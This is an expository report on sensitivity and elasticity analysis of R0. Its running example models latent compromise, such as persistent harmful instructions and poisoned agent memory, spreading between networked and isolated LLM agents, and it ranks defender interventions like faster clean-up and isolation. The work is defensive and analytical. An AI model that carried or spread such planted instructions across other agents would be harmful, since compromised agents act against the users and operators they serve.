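# Sensitivity and elasticity analysis of R0 for ranking interventions across host types

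## Host types, the next-generation matrix and R0

Sensitivity and elasticity analysis of R0 is a way to find which change to a spreading process would slow it most. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of new infections that one typical infected host causes while nearly all other hosts are still uninfected. It is close to 1 for seasonal influenza and between 12 and 18 for measles, according to *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022). Sensitivity is the change in R0 per unit change in a quantity that affects it, and elasticity is the percentage change in R0 per one percent change in that quantity. Both tools come from demography, where they help to find the birth or survival rate that most affects a population's growth. They also apply to infections because a host that infects another can be treated mathematically as a parent with offspring. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and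 Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, call each new infection an "epidemiological birth".

Sensitivity and elasticity analysis of R0 is used to find which single improvement to one class of host would most reduce spread in a mixed population, such as adults and children, people and mosquitoes, or laptops and servers. This requires following infections through several rounds. The class with the most infections may be a poor target because its members may pass little on. The class whose members infect the most others may also be a poor target, if the hosts they infect don't pass the infection on.

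### Counting infections by type

A host type is a class of hosts that a model treats as alike in how they catch, pass on and lose an infection. The next-generation matrix, K, has one row and one column per type. Its entry k_ij is the expected number of type-i hosts that one infected type-j host infects over its infectious period.

This report uses a two-type example from Matsuoka (2026), *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, that is small enough to follow by hand. The hosts are AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools such as email, file access or a command line. An infection is a lasting compromise, such as a harmful instruction that stays in an agent's memory or settings and spreads from there to other agents. Type N agents are networked and can write messages or shared records. Type S agents are more isolated but still read some of what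 N agents produce.

| | Caused by one infected N | Caused by one infected S |
|---|---|---|
| New N infections | k_NN = 0.75 | k_NS = 0.55 |
| New S infections | k_SN = 0.40 | k_SS = 0.45 |
| Total | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Matsuoka says these values are synthetic, not field estimates. They illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about real fleets, and they are separate from measurements of spread among agents.

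Anyone who copies such a matrix from a paper should check whether its rows or its columns represent the source of infection. Matsuoka and *Reproduction matrix for an epidemic and lockdowns in a city* (2020) use rows, while the table above follows Diekmann and colleagues in using columns. Transposing the matrix leaves R0 unchanged but swaps the two sets of weights derived in the next few paragraphs, and the ranking of interventions depends on those weights.

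### From one generation to the next

Suppose 100 S agents are infected and no N agents are. Each S agent causes 0.55 new N infections and 0.45 new S infections on average, so the next generation has 55 N and 45 S. Those 55 N agents then cause 0.75 × 55 = 41.25 new N infections and the 45 S agents cause 0.55 × 45 = 24.75, for a total of 66. The same calculation for new S infections gives 42.25. "Multiplying by K" means doing this calculation for each generation. The table below shows four generations from two opposite starting points. Growth is the size of each generation divided by that of the previous one.

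| Generation | From 100 N: new infections | Growth | Share N | From 100 S: new infections | Growth | Share N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100% | 100 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 115.0 | 1.150 | 65.2% | 100.0 | 1.000 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 126.3 | 1.098 | 62.0% | 108.3 | 1.083 | 61.0% |
| 3 | 138.0 | 1.093 | 61.7% | 118.2 | 1.091 | 61.6% |
| 4 | 150.8 | 1.092 | 61.6% | 129.1 | 1.092 | 61.6% |

Both outbreaks end up with the same composition, about 61.6 per cent N and 38.4 per cent S, and both grow by the same factor, 1.092. That composition is the case mix, w: the proportions of host types among new infections once growth has settled. In the language of linear algebra w is the right eigenvector of K, the one mix that K enlarges or shrinks without altering its proportions (Kw = R0·w). The factor by which K scales it is the dominant eigenvalue, and that is R0. For two types there is a formula.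 Add the diagonal entries to get the trace, 1.20; subtract the product of the off-diagonal entries from the product of the diagonal ones to get the determinant, 0.1175; then

R0 = ½ (trace + √(trace² − 4 × determinant)) = ½ (1.20 + √0.97) = 1.092.

The matrix has a second eigenvalue, 0.108, and its ratio to the first determines how quickly the starting mix stops mattering. Here the gap between the current mix and the settled one shrinks about tenfold per generation. In Brouwer's example with adults and children, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.3, and the gap shrinks by only about a third per generation.

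The case mix also gives the word "typical" its meaning in the definition of R0. R0 is the average of the column totals of K, weighted by the case mix: 1.15 × 0.616 + 1.00 × 0.384 = 1.092. *A framework for studying transients in marine metapopulations* (2021) proves that this holds for any next-generation matrix. Weighting by each type's share of the population does not give R0 in general. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* explains that this average is wrong when the hosts most likely to catch the infection also pass on more (or less) of it than others do. One of Brouwer's matrices shows the problem. A type 1 host causes 0.7 infections, all of type 1, and a type 2 host causes 1.2, of which 0.4 are of type 1 and 0.8 of type 2. If nine hosts in ten were type 2, the population average would be 1.15, which suggests that an outbreak would grow, but R0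 is 0.8, so it would die out.

The threshold is R0 = 1. Early spread grows in expectation above it and dies out below it. At a value only slightly above 1, such as 1.092, many single introductions will still die out by chance.

In the agent example, neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, since k_NN and k_SS are both below 1. The outbreak grows because N and S agents infect each other. When both diagonal entries are below 1, Matsuoka gives the exact condition for this cross-infection to push R0 above 1, which is that k_SN × k_NS must exceed (1 − k_NN) × (1 − k_SS). Here 0.220 exceeds 0.1375. In the paper's controlled version of the fleet, which adds message isolation, quarantined imports, settings that agents cannot alter and faster removal, R0 falls to 0.381. But all four matrix entries drop together, so the comparison doesn't help a defender who can adopt only one of those measures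 choose between them.

Van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, cautions that an established infection can persist with R0 somewhat below 1 in some models, including some with imperfect vaccines or several interacting groups. In such models, an intervention that lowers R0 to 0.98 may not eliminate the infection.

### Reproductive value

The two outbreaks in the table eventually grow at the same rate, but they differ in size. After four generations, the one that began among N agents has 150.8 new infections and the one that began among S agents has 129.1. The S-to-N ratio, 0.856, stays constant from then on. An infection in an S agent therefore contributes 0.856 times as much to the outbreak's later size as an infection in an N agent.

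The reproductive value, v, measures how much one new infection of each type contributes to later spread, and is the left eigenvector of K. The term comes from population biology, where *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* defines it as the expected genetic contribution of one individual, at a given stage of life, to future generations. Reproductive value differs from the number of infections a host causes directly. An S agent causes 1.00 infections and an N agent 1.15, a ratio of 0.870, but the ratio of their reproductive values is a little lower because a larger share of the agents infected by an S agent are also S. In other matrices the difference is large. For example, a host that infects ten others has a reproductive value of zero if none of them can infect anyone.

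The vector w describes how new infections are distributed across host types, and v describes how much an infection in each type contributes to later infections. The sensitivity of R0 to any single entry of K depends only on w and v.

Whether the case mix settles to a single long-run pattern depends on where K has zeros. If every type can infect every other, directly or through intermediaries, only one case mix is possible in the long run. If not, as often happens with several strains of a disease, *Mathematical epidemiology* notes that K may have several such mixes, each with its own reproduction number. Where infection strictly alternates between types, as it does between people and mosquitoes, the mix swings back and forth from one generation to the next, and R0 is the average growth per generation. *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* explains that modellers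 of such diseases often report R0 squared, the growth over a full cycle from person to person, so it is easy to compare a squared figure with an unsquared one by mistake.

### Building K from rates

Nobody observes an entry like 0.75 directly, but a defender can estimate and change the rates at which an infected host passes the infection on and gets cleaned up. The standard construction splits these rates between two matrices. The transmission matrix, F, holds the rates at which infected hosts in each state create new infections. The removal matrix, V, holds the rates at which infected hosts leave each infected state, by clean-up, death or a change of state. The next-generation matrix, K, is F times the inverse of V.

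Take a single host type with two infected states: latent (infected, but not yet passing anything on) and infectious. The numbers are invented. A latent host becomes infectious at a rate of 0.4 per day, and clean-up catches latent hosts at 0.1 per day, so hosts leave the latent state at 0.5 per day in total. Clean-up removes infectious hosts at 0.25 per day. An infectious host creates 0.3 new infections per day, and every new infection starts out latent. With the latent state first and the infectious state second:

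```
F = |  0    0.3  |     V = |  0.5   0    |     V⁻¹ = |  2.0   0   |
    |  0    0    |         | -0.4   0.25 |           |  3.2   4.0 |
```

The diagonal of V contains the total rate of leaving each state, and the −0.4 accounts for the hosts that move from the latent state to the infectious one. As Diekmann and colleagues explain, each entry of the inverse is the expected time that a host now in the column's state will spend in the row's state. A newly infected host spends 2 days latent on average. It has a 0.4/0.5 = 80 per cent chance of becoming infectious, and infectious hosts remain so for 4 days on average, so its expected infectious time is 3.2 days. Multiplying by F gives the expected number of new infections, 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96.

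The product of F and V⁻¹ has a second row of zeros because no host enters the infectious state at the moment of infection. Diekmann and colleagues recommend deleting such states and keeping only those in which newly infected hosts can start. This doesn't change the non-zero eigenvalues, so R0 stays the same. Here it leaves a single entry, R0 = 0.96, so the infection dies out. With two host types that each have a latent and an infectious state, the same steps reduce four infected states to a two-by-two K. Each k_ij is the product of three factors: the rate at which an infectious type-j host infects type-i hosts, the chance that a type-j infection survives latency, and the mean time a type-j host stays infectious. If there is no latent state, k_ij is the infection rate multiplied by the mean infectious time.

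Agents with very different infection histories can produce the same matrix entry. An agent that infects 0.075 peers a day for ten days and one that infects 0.75 peers in a single day both give 0.75. R0 measures growth per generation, while the growth rate, r, measures it per unit of time. Diekmann and colleagues prove that R0 exceeds 1 exactly when r is positive, so either number shows whether an outbreak grows, but a higher R0 does not necessarily mean faster growth.

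The split between F and V also involves a choice. *The Failure of R0* illustrates this with a deliberately artificial example that adds the same term to both new infections and removals. With transmission at 2 per unit of time and removal at 1, the reproduction number is 2. Adding 5 to both leaves the outbreak unchanged but lowers the number to (2 + 5)/(1 + 5), or about 1.17. Both values are above the threshold of 1, and Diekmann and colleagues confirm that all legitimate splits give values on the same side of it. They argue that the meaning of each event, not the algebra, must decide whether it belongs in F or V. That meaning is obvious for most diseases but may not be for software. When an agent restarts and reloads a poisoned memory file, a modeller could count a new infection or the continuation of an old one. The choice alters R0 and could alter the resulting ranking of interventions,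 so an analyst should state it.

### What K takes for granted

K describes the start of an outbreak, when almost every host that an infected host meets is uninfected. Its entries shrink as infections accumulate, which is why *Identifying the Relative Priorities of Subpopulations for Containing Infectious Disease Spread* uses a matrix that changes over time. The simplest correction, which Brouwer gives, is to multiply R0 by the fraction of hosts still susceptible. In the agent example, the product falls from 1.092 to 1 when only about 8.5 per cent of the agents in each class are no longer available to infect.

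The calculation also assumes that rates are constant and that infected hosts, given their types, act independently of one another. Matsuoka lists ways that real fleets break these assumptions: agents share model backends and credentials, defenders adapt, and connections change. A shared backend is probably the most serious problem, because an instruction that works on one agent is then likely to work on its neighbours too. The average number of new infections, and therefore R0, might stay the same while the range of possible outcomes becomes far wider. K also leaves out infections that no infected host caused, such as those from a poisoned software release that reaches thousands of agents at once, which Matsuoka calls an external event.

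Finally, dividing a population into types assumes that the variation left within each type is negligible, as *Behavioral selection in structured populations* says of evolutionary models. Van den Driessche gives a formula that shows how much this variation can matter when hosts differ in activity and the more active ones both catch and pass on proportionally more infection. In that case, R0 equals the mean number of infections per host plus the variance divided by the mean. Take a type in which half the hosts would cause 0.2 infections each and half would cause 1.6. The mean is 0.9 and the variance is 0.49, so R0 is 1.44 and the infection can spread. An analyst who treated the type as uniform would use only the mean and expect the infection to die out.

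## How R0 responds to a change in one matrix entry

The direct way to find out how much an entry of K matters is to change it slightly, leave the others alone and recompute R0. This is quick with two host types, but takes 256 separate calculations with the 16 age groups common in epidemic models. A formula that uses only the case mix, w, and the reproductive value, v, gives the effect of every entry at once. It also shows why some entries matter more than others, which the separate calculations don't.

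### Deriving the sensitivity

Start from the equation that defines the case mix, Kw = R0·w, and change K by a small amount ΔK. R0 then changes by some amount ΔR0 and the case mix shifts by some amount Δw. The new values must satisfy the same equation:

```
(K + ΔK)(w + Δw) = (R0 + ΔR0)(w + Δw)
```

Multiply this out. Kw and R0·w are equal, so they cancel. ΔK·Δw and ΔR0·Δw are products of two small quantities, so drop them. That leaves

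```
K·Δw + ΔK·w = R0·Δw + ΔR0·w
```

The awkward term is Δw, because nobody knows in advance how the case mix will shift. Multiplying both sides on the left by v removes it. Since v is the left eigenvector, vK = R0·v, so the first term on each side becomes R0·(v·Δw) and the two cancel:

```
v·ΔK·w = ΔR0 × (v·w)
```

Here v·w is the sum of each type's reproductive value times its share of the case mix. If only the entry k_ij changes, the left side is v_i × Δk_ij × w_j, and dividing through gives the sensitivity:

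```
s_ij = ∂R0/∂k_ij = v_i w_j / (v·w)
```

Caswell (2010), in *Reproductive value, the stable stage distribution*, gives this derivation for population growth matrices, and Korir and Vizi (2025), in *Eigenvector-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Contact Patterns in Epidemic Modeling*, repeat it for K. Korir and Vizi drop the two Δw terms before multiplying by v, which is not valid in general, but their final formula is correct. Any intervention changes who gets infected as well as how many. But because the Δw terms cancel, the shift in case mix from a small intervention has no first-order effect on R0, so an analyst can calculate the effect using the old case mix.

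The formula doesn't require an explicit expression for R0. *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* (2015) makes this point about a model in which R0 has no explicit expression but its sensitivities have exact ones.

R0 is more sensitive to an entry when the entry's source type is common among cases and each case of its target type leads to many later cases. The entry's size affects this sensitivity only through v and w.

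### The sensitivities in the agent example

For Matsuoka's two classes of agent, the case mix is 0.616 N and 0.384 S, and the reproductive values are 1 for N and 0.856 for S. So v·w = 0.616 + 0.856 × 0.384 = 0.945. The sensitivity of the N-to-S entry, for example, is 0.856 × 0.616 / 0.945 = 0.558. The last two columns below compare the R0 predicted by the formula with the exact R0 after reducing one entry at a time by 0.10, from a starting R0 of 1.092.

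| Route | Entry | Sensitivity | Predicted R0 | Exact R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.75 | 0.652 | 1.027 | 1.030 |
| N to S | 0.40 | 0.558 | 1.037 | 1.033 |
| S to N | 0.55 | 0.406 | 1.052 | 1.050 |
| S to S | 0.45 | 0.348 | 1.058 | 1.060 |

The N-to-S entry is the smallest of the four but has the second-highest sensitivity. N agents make up most cases, so a change in how many S agents each one infects is multiplied across many cases, and those S agents contribute almost as much to later spread as N agents do. Transposing the matrix or confusing v with w would swap the sensitivities 0.558 and 0.406. Sources differ in which letter they use for each vector, and Sanchez (2026), in *What R0 Deletes*, uses v for the case mix and w for the reproductive value.

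The prediction errors in the table come from the curvature of R0. Wijaya and Aldila (2017), in *Analysis of a network-based SIR model*, note that R0 is a convex function of the diagonal entries. Each further cut to within-type spread therefore lowers R0 by less than the one before, and the formula overstates the benefit. With two types, R0 is a concave function of each off-diagonal entry, so the formula understates the benefit of cutting between-type spread.

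The case mix would be enough, without reproductive value, if every type caused the same total number of infections. All reproductive values would then be equal, and the sensitivity of an entry would be its source's share of cases. Real populations seem to be fairly far from this case. Sanchez combined estimated contact patterns for 177 countries with age-specific susceptibility to COVID-19 and measured the angle between w and v, which is zero when the two are proportional. The median was 26 degrees, and the angle exceeded 40 degrees in some countries. In the agent example it is about 9 degrees. In Italy, people aged 60 to 64 had 7.5 per cent of the infections but only 4.1 per cent of the reproductive value, with each scaled to add up to 100 per cent across ages.

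Unequal susceptibility explains much of this gap. Sanchez's algebra implies that if contact between groups is symmetric and the groups differ only in susceptibility, a group's reproductive value is proportional to its share of cases divided by its susceptibility. A highly susceptible group gets many infections but doesn't pass on correspondingly more.

### Elasticity and its sum rules

Sensitivity compares equal absolute changes. But a cut of 0.10 removes 13 per cent of the N-to-N entry and 25 per cent of the N-to-S entry, and the second may be much harder to achieve. Elasticity compares equal percentage changes instead:

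```
e_ij = (k_ij / R0) × s_ij
```

For N to N this is 0.75 × 0.652 / 1.092 = 0.448, so a 1 per cent cut to that entry lowers R0 by about 0.45 per cent. The full set, with totals that allow for rounding, is:

| | From N | From S | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To N | 0.448 | 0.204 | 0.652 |
| To S | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.348 |
| Column sum | 0.652 | 0.348 | 1 |

The four elasticities sum to one, and each type's column sum equals its row sum. Both facts hold for any K for which the formula works. To prove the second, substitute the sensitivity formula into the column for type j:

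```
Σ_i e_ij = w_j × (Σ_i v_i k_ij) / (R0 × v·w)
         = w_j × R0·v_j / (R0 × v·w)
         = v_j w_j / (v·w)
```

The middle step uses vK = R0·v. Summing along row j instead, and using Kw = R0·w, gives the same total, called the class elasticity, which is 0.652 for N and 0.348 for S. The class elasticities of all types sum to (v·w)/(v·w) = 1. The first rule also follows without algebra, because raising every entry of K by 1 per cent must raise R0 by exactly 1 per cent.

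The elasticities are easier to understand if we trace who infected whom, from an infection late in a large outbreak back towards the start. Far from either end of this chain, e_ij is the expected proportion of links that run from type j to type i. The proportions sum to one because every link runs between some pair of types. A type's row and column sums are equal because each agent along the chain is infected once and infects the next agent once. With two types, the cross-elasticities are equal even though the entries are 0.40 and 0.55, because a chain that crosses from N to S must cross back before it can cross again. N agents make up 61.6 per cent of all infections but 65.2 per cent of those along the chains, because an infection in an N agent leads to more later infections on average.

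A column of K contains everything a type passes on, and a row contains everything it catches. Because the elasticities in a type's row and column have the same sum, a given percentage cut to its infectivity has the same first-order effect on R0 as the same percentage cut to its susceptibility. The effects are equal for cuts of any size, because scaling a row of K gives a matrix with the same eigenvalues as scaling the matching column. Halving either what N agents pass on or what they catch gives an R0 of 0.746, and halving either one for S agents gives 0.910. However, the two measures protect different agents. N agents make up about 60 per cent of new infections after the cut to their infectivity and about 43 per cent after the cut to their susceptibility.

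Because elasticities can be added together, analysts can also group them by route. *Persistence of Pathogens with Short Infectious Periods in Seasonal Tick Populations* sums the relevant entries to compare three ways in which ticks acquire an infection. In *Transmission Graphs and Next-Generation Matrices for Complex Tick-Borne Disease Systems*, Davis uses such composite elasticities to compare hosts and vectors as well.

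Sensitivities are less suitable than elasticities for ranking groups. *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* defines cumulative versions of both measures for each age group by summing over the other index. With rows as the newly infected type, summing s_ij over all sources gives v_i times a constant, which ranks groups by reproductive value regardless of how many cases each group has. Summing over targets ranks groups only by their share of cases. Class elasticity combines reproductive value and share of cases.

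### Why a contribution is not the effect of removal

*Competition and resource depletion shape the thermal response of population fitness*, a study of mosquitoes, describes the product of an elasticity and the growth factor as the absolute contribution of a matrix entry. In the agent example these contributions add up to R0, but closing a route would not necessarily reduce R0 by that route's contribution.

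| Route | Elasticity | Contribution to R0 | Fall in R0 if the route closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.448 | 0.489 | 0.347 |
| N to S | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.342 |
| S to N | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.342 |
| S to S | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

Closing the N-to-S route lowers R0 almost as much as closing the N-to-N route, although its elasticity is less than half as large. Without that route, N agents cannot infect S agents, so the loop between the classes stops contributing to growth and R0 falls to 0.75, the value for N agents alone. Elasticities describe small changes accurately, but a defender who can shut a route completely should recompute R0 with that entry set to zero.

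### Origins in demography

The formula was known long before anyone applied it to infections. Caswell traces it to Jacobi in 1846 and says others have rediscovered it many times since. He first came across it in the proceedings of a 1967 engineering conference.

In biology, an early version came from Hamilton's 1966 work on ageing, in which he studied how a change in mortality or fertility at a given age affects a population's growth rate. Goodman pointed out in 1971 that the age distribution and reproductive value determine this effect. These results applied only to populations sorted by age, until Caswell extended them in 1978 to populations sorted in any other way, such as by size, developmental stage or location.

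Elasticities followed in the 1980s. Caswell and Naiman (1984) discussed the relative contribution of each reproductive pathway to population growth, using Atlantic salmon as an example, and de Kroon and colleagues set out elasticities for population matrices in 1986. De Kroon (2000), in *Elasticities*, says they indicate the relative "importance" of transitions in the life cycle (quotation marks in the original). By then ecologists were using them to choose management targets. Benton and Grant (1999), in *Elasticity analysis as an important tool in evolutionary and population ecology*, recommend them for finding the parts of a life history that management should focus on, while acknowledging limitations. Matser and colleagues brought the method to next-generation matrices in 2009, in work on tick-borne infections.

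The mathematics carried over unchanged because both kinds of matrix have non-negative entries and a dominant eigenvalue, but the interpretation changed. A population matrix usually projects a population forward by a fixed time, such as a year, while K projects it forward by a generation. Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, show how to build K from a population matrix by separating reproduction from survival.

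Deciding which cells count as newborn is the same kind of choice as splitting a matrix into F and V, and it alters elasticities as well as R0. In the simplest case, a cell completes its cycle and divides with probability p. R0 is 2p if both resulting cells count as newborn, but p/(1 − p) if one counts as the surviving mother. At p = 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in p raises 2p by 1 per cent and p/(1 − p) by about 2.5 per cent. Elasticities from two models of the same outbreak are comparable only if the same events count as new infections in both.

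The research on ageing also shows that choosing between absolute and proportional changes can change the conclusion. Hamilton found that the same absolute change in mortality has less effect on growth at older ages, and concluded that ageing was bound to evolve. Caswell reports that Baudisch later found that the effect of a proportional change can grow with age, so Hamilton's conclusion doesn't extend to proportional changes. The disagreement is milder in the agent example, where the N-to-S route has a much higher sensitivity than the S-to-N route but their elasticities are equal.

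### Entries that are zero

An entry of zero has an elasticity of zero, because a percentage change leaves it at zero. Its sensitivity, however, is usually positive. Wijaya and Aldila note that when each host type can infect every other, directly or through intermediaries, all sensitivities are positive, including those of zero entries. A high sensitivity for a zero entry indicates a transmission route that would be dangerous if it opened.

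Sanchez gives a small matrix that is an extreme example of this, although not for this purpose. In it, group 2 infects both groups, group 1 infects only itself, and R0 is 0.6.

| Route | Entry | Sensitivity | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The largest entry by far has no influence on R0, because infections that enter group 1 never get back to group 2 and die out in group 1. The entry for the missing route from group 1 to group 2 is zero, but it has by far the highest sensitivity. If each infected group 1 host infected just 0.14 group 2 hosts on average, R0 would rise from 0.6 to 1. The sensitivity correctly identifies this route as the one to worry about, but using it alone would overestimate the new R0 as 1.53, because R0 rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

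The 2-to-1 route can still lead to many infections even though R0 has zero sensitivity to it. Once the case mix settles, 87 per cent of infections are in group 1, and all of these descend from infections that crossed by that route. A single infection in group 2 causes 2.6 new ones in the next generation before the outbreak fades. Blocking the route would prevent most of these infections and leave R0 at 0.6. Sanchez calls the matrix a caricature and finds that national contact patterns are much less lopsided.

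Analysts also have to decide which zero entries could change. Some are zero because a setting or policy closes a transmission route, and a careless update could open it. Others are zero because transmission is physically impossible, so their sensitivities don't matter in practice, however large they are.

### Infections that alternate between two types

When people infect only mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect only people, both diagonal entries of K are zero and R0 is the square root of the product of the other two. Raising either of these two by 1 per cent raises R0 by half a per cent, so each has an elasticity of one half, whatever its size. This matches the share of each type of infection in a long chain, where half the links run from people to mosquitoes and half from mosquitoes to people.

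*Modeling parasite clearance and transmission delays in American Cutaneous Leishmaniasis transmission dynamics* reports a result of this form for a disease spread by sandflies. A 10 per cent increase in the number of either host animals or sandflies raises R0 by 5 per cent.

Entry-level elasticities therefore do not help decide which direction of transmission to target. The sensitivities do differ, but mainly because the entries are on different scales. Suppose one infected person infects 8 mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects 0.5 people, so that R0 is 2. The sensitivities are 0.125 for the first entry and 2 for the second. The second is sixteen times larger because a change of 0.1 is a much larger fraction of 0.5 than of 8. The choice should depend on how large a percentage cut a defender can achieve in each direction, and at what cost. The zero diagonal entries again should not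 be ignored, since each has a sensitivity of one half. If each infected person also infected 0.1 other people directly, R0 would rise by about 0.05.

*Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* describes the custom of reporting R0 squared for diseases such as dengue. Squaring R0 doubles every elasticity, so the two elasticities of one half each become one, and their total becomes two. Rankings within one study stay the same.

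### Groups that barely infect each other

The derivation assumes that K has one dominant eigenvalue, with one case mix and one set of reproductive values. Korir and Vizi guarantee this by assuming that every entry of K is positive. If some groups in K never infect each other, the formula can give a misleading result or no result.

If two separate networks have reproduction numbers of 1.2 and 1.1, R0 for the whole system is the larger, 1.2. The sensitivity of R0 is therefore 1 to the first network's reproduction number and 0 to the second's. An analyst who ranked the networks by sensitivity would ignore the second, where an outbreak would grow by 10 per cent per generation. Once defenders reduce the first network's reproduction number below 1.1, R0 equals the second's, and more work on the first doesn't lower it further.

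If both networks have a value of 1.2, any mixture of the two is a valid case mix, and software will return an arbitrary one. With equal weights, the formula gives each network a sensitivity of 0.5. This is too high for a decrease, because lowering one network's value alone leaves R0 at 1.2, and too low for an increase, because raising one network's value raises R0 by the same amount.

One-way links can cause a different failure. If both diagonal entries in Sanchez's matrix were 0.6, the formula would divide by zero, because v·w would be zero. R0 would then have no finite sensitivity to the return route's entry, and raising that entry from 0 to 0.01 would raise R0 from 0.6 to 0.74.

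Adding a weak connection restores a unique answer but doesn't make it dependable. Suppose the two networks have within-network entries of 1.20 and 1.19, and an infection in either causes 0.001 infections in the other. The first network's entry has a sensitivity of 0.99. Cutting that entry by 0.02, less than 2 per cent, lowers its sensitivity to 0.01 and shifts almost all the influence on R0 to the second network. A second eigenvalue of K close to R0 is a sign of this problem. Here it is 1.190 against an R0 of 1.200, whereas in the agent example it is 0.108 against 1.092. When the second eigenvalue is close to R0, computing R0 separately for each group is a better guide for defenders than the sensitivities.

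## From matrix entries to transmission and removal rates

Defenders usually control rates, such as how many messages an agent sends per day or how quickly a scanner removes a harmful instruction, rather than the entries of K directly. One rate can affect several entries. For example, scanning N agents more often shortens every N infection and so lowers both entries in the N column. To find the effect on R0, an analyst works out how each entry changes with the rate and then how R0 changes with each entry. The sensitivity formula, s_ij = v_i w_j / (v·w), gives the second step, and matrix calculus combines it with the first.

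### Differentiating with respect to a matrix

Each entry of K may depend on many rates, so a full table of derivatives would need three dimensions, one each for row, column and rate. Caswell (2008), in *Perturbation analysis of nonlinear matrix population models*, avoids the third dimension by stacking the columns of a matrix into one long column, an operation called vec. In the agent example, vec K is (0.75, 0.40, 0.55, 0.45), for the routes N to N, N to S, S to N and S to S. The derivatives of vec K with respect to p rates then fit in an ordinary table with four rows and p columns.

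The other new tool is the Kronecker product, written ⊗. In A ⊗ B, each entry of A becomes a block: that entry multiplied by the whole of B. For two columns, w ⊗ v is

```
w ⊗ v = (w_N v_N, w_N v_S, w_S v_N, w_S v_S)
```

These are the numerators of the four sensitivities, in the same order as vec K. All the sensitivities therefore fit in one expression, arranged as a row:

```
dR0/d(vec K) = (w ⊗ v) / (v·w) = (0.652, 0.558, 0.406, 0.348)
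```

Caswell derives the equivalent result for population growth from a 1934 theorem by Roth, vec(ABC) = (Cᵀ ⊗ A) vec B, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If A is v, B is dK (the change in K) and C is w, then v·dK·w becomes the row wᵀ ⊗ v multiplied by vec(dK).

The chain rule now works as it does for ordinary functions. For any parameter θ,

```
dR0/dθ = dR0/d(vec K) × d(vec K)/dθ
```

Matsuoka gives no rates for the two classes, so this example assumes defenders clean up infected N agents at 0.2 per day and S agents at 0.05 per day. Infections then last an average of 5 days in N agents and 20 days in S agents. Both entries in the N column are inversely proportional to the N clean-up rate, so their derivatives are −0.75/0.2 = −3.75 and −0.40/0.2 = −2. The derivatives of the two S column entries are zero. The derivative of R0 is 0.652 × (−3.75) + 0.558 × (−2) = −3.56, so raising the N clean-up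 rate by 0.01 per day lowers R0 by about 0.036.

### Sensitivity to F and V

With more infected states, the entries of K quickly become complicated functions of the rates, because K contains the inverse of V. It is easier to differentiate F and V directly. V multiplied by its inverse is always the identity matrix, so a small change in V must leave that product unchanged:

```
dV·V⁻¹ + V·d(V⁻¹) = 0,   so   d(V⁻¹) = −V⁻¹·dV·V⁻¹
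```

This is the matrix version of the rule that the derivative of 1/a is −1/a². Since K = FV⁻¹, the product rule gives

```
dK = dF·V⁻¹ + F·d(V⁻¹) = (dF − K·dV)·V⁻¹
```

Now put this into dR0 = v·dK·w / (v·w), write x for V⁻¹w, and use vK = R0·v:

```
dR0 = (v·dF·x − R0 × v·dV·x) / (v·w)

∂R0/∂F_ij = v_i x_j / (v·w)
∂R0/∂V_ij = −R0 v_i x_j / (v·w)
```

Each entry of V⁻¹ is an expected time, so x_j is the expected time that a new infection drawn from the case mix will spend in state j. R0 is therefore most sensitive to a transmission rate when infected hosts spend a long time in the source state and the infections they create lead to many others. In these formulas i and j stand for infected states, not host types. v and w must come from the full K, including states that no host enters at the moment of infection. Such a state has no share of the case mix, but a host that reaches it can still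 infect others, so the state's reproductive value is usually positive.

Multiplying each sensitivity by its entry and dividing by R0 gives the elasticities, and their sums are simple:

```
Sum over F:   v·F·x / (R0 × v·w) = v·K·w / (R0 × v·w) = 1
Sum over V:  −v·V·x / (v·w)      = −v·w / (v·w)       = −1
```

The second line uses Vx = w. Together the elasticities sum to zero, so speeding up every rate by the same percentage leaves R0 unchanged. If agents infect one another twice as fast and defenders also clean them up twice as fast, each infection causes as many new ones as before, but the outbreak unfolds in half the time.

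### Faster clean-up in the agent example

With one infectious state per type, each column of K is inversely proportional to that type's removal rate, so the elasticity of R0 to that rate is the negative of that type's class elasticity.

| | N agents | S agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of R0 to clean-up rate | −0.652 | −0.348 |
| R0 after 10% faster clean-up | 1.028 | 1.058 |
| Speed-up needed to bring R0 to 1 | 15% | 33% |
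| Sensitivity of R0 to clean-up rate | −3.56 | −7.60 |
| R0 after adding 0.01 per day | 1.059 | 1.030 |

The first three rows do not depend on the clean-up rates. The elasticities predict an R0 of 1.021 after a 10 per cent speed-up for N, slightly below the exact 1.028, mainly because cleaning up 10 per cent faster shortens infections by 9.1 per cent, not 10. Speeding up clean-up by 10 per cent in both classes divides R0 by 1.1, bringing it to 0.993 and stopping the outbreak.

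The last two rows, which depend on the invented rates, reverse the ranking. Adding 0.01 per day speeds up clean-up by 5 per cent for N agents but by 20 per cent for S agents, which start from a much lower rate. A defender who can make any existing process 10 per cent faster should start with N. One who can add the same number of scans per day to either class should look at the absolute comparison, then at the number of agents in each class, which determines the cost.

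### Rates that move hosts between infected states

Some rates move the host to another infected state instead of ending the infection. Each of these rates appears in V twice, once as a departure and once as an arrival, and the two effects partly cancel.

In the earlier one-type example with a latent state, R0 was 0.96. The elasticity of R0 is −1 to the total rate of leaving the latent state and +1 to the arrival entry. Activation (becoming infectious) makes up 80 per cent of the exit rate, so its elasticity is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2.

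| Rate | Value per day | Elasticity of R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.3 | +1 |
| Activation | 0.4 | +0.2 |
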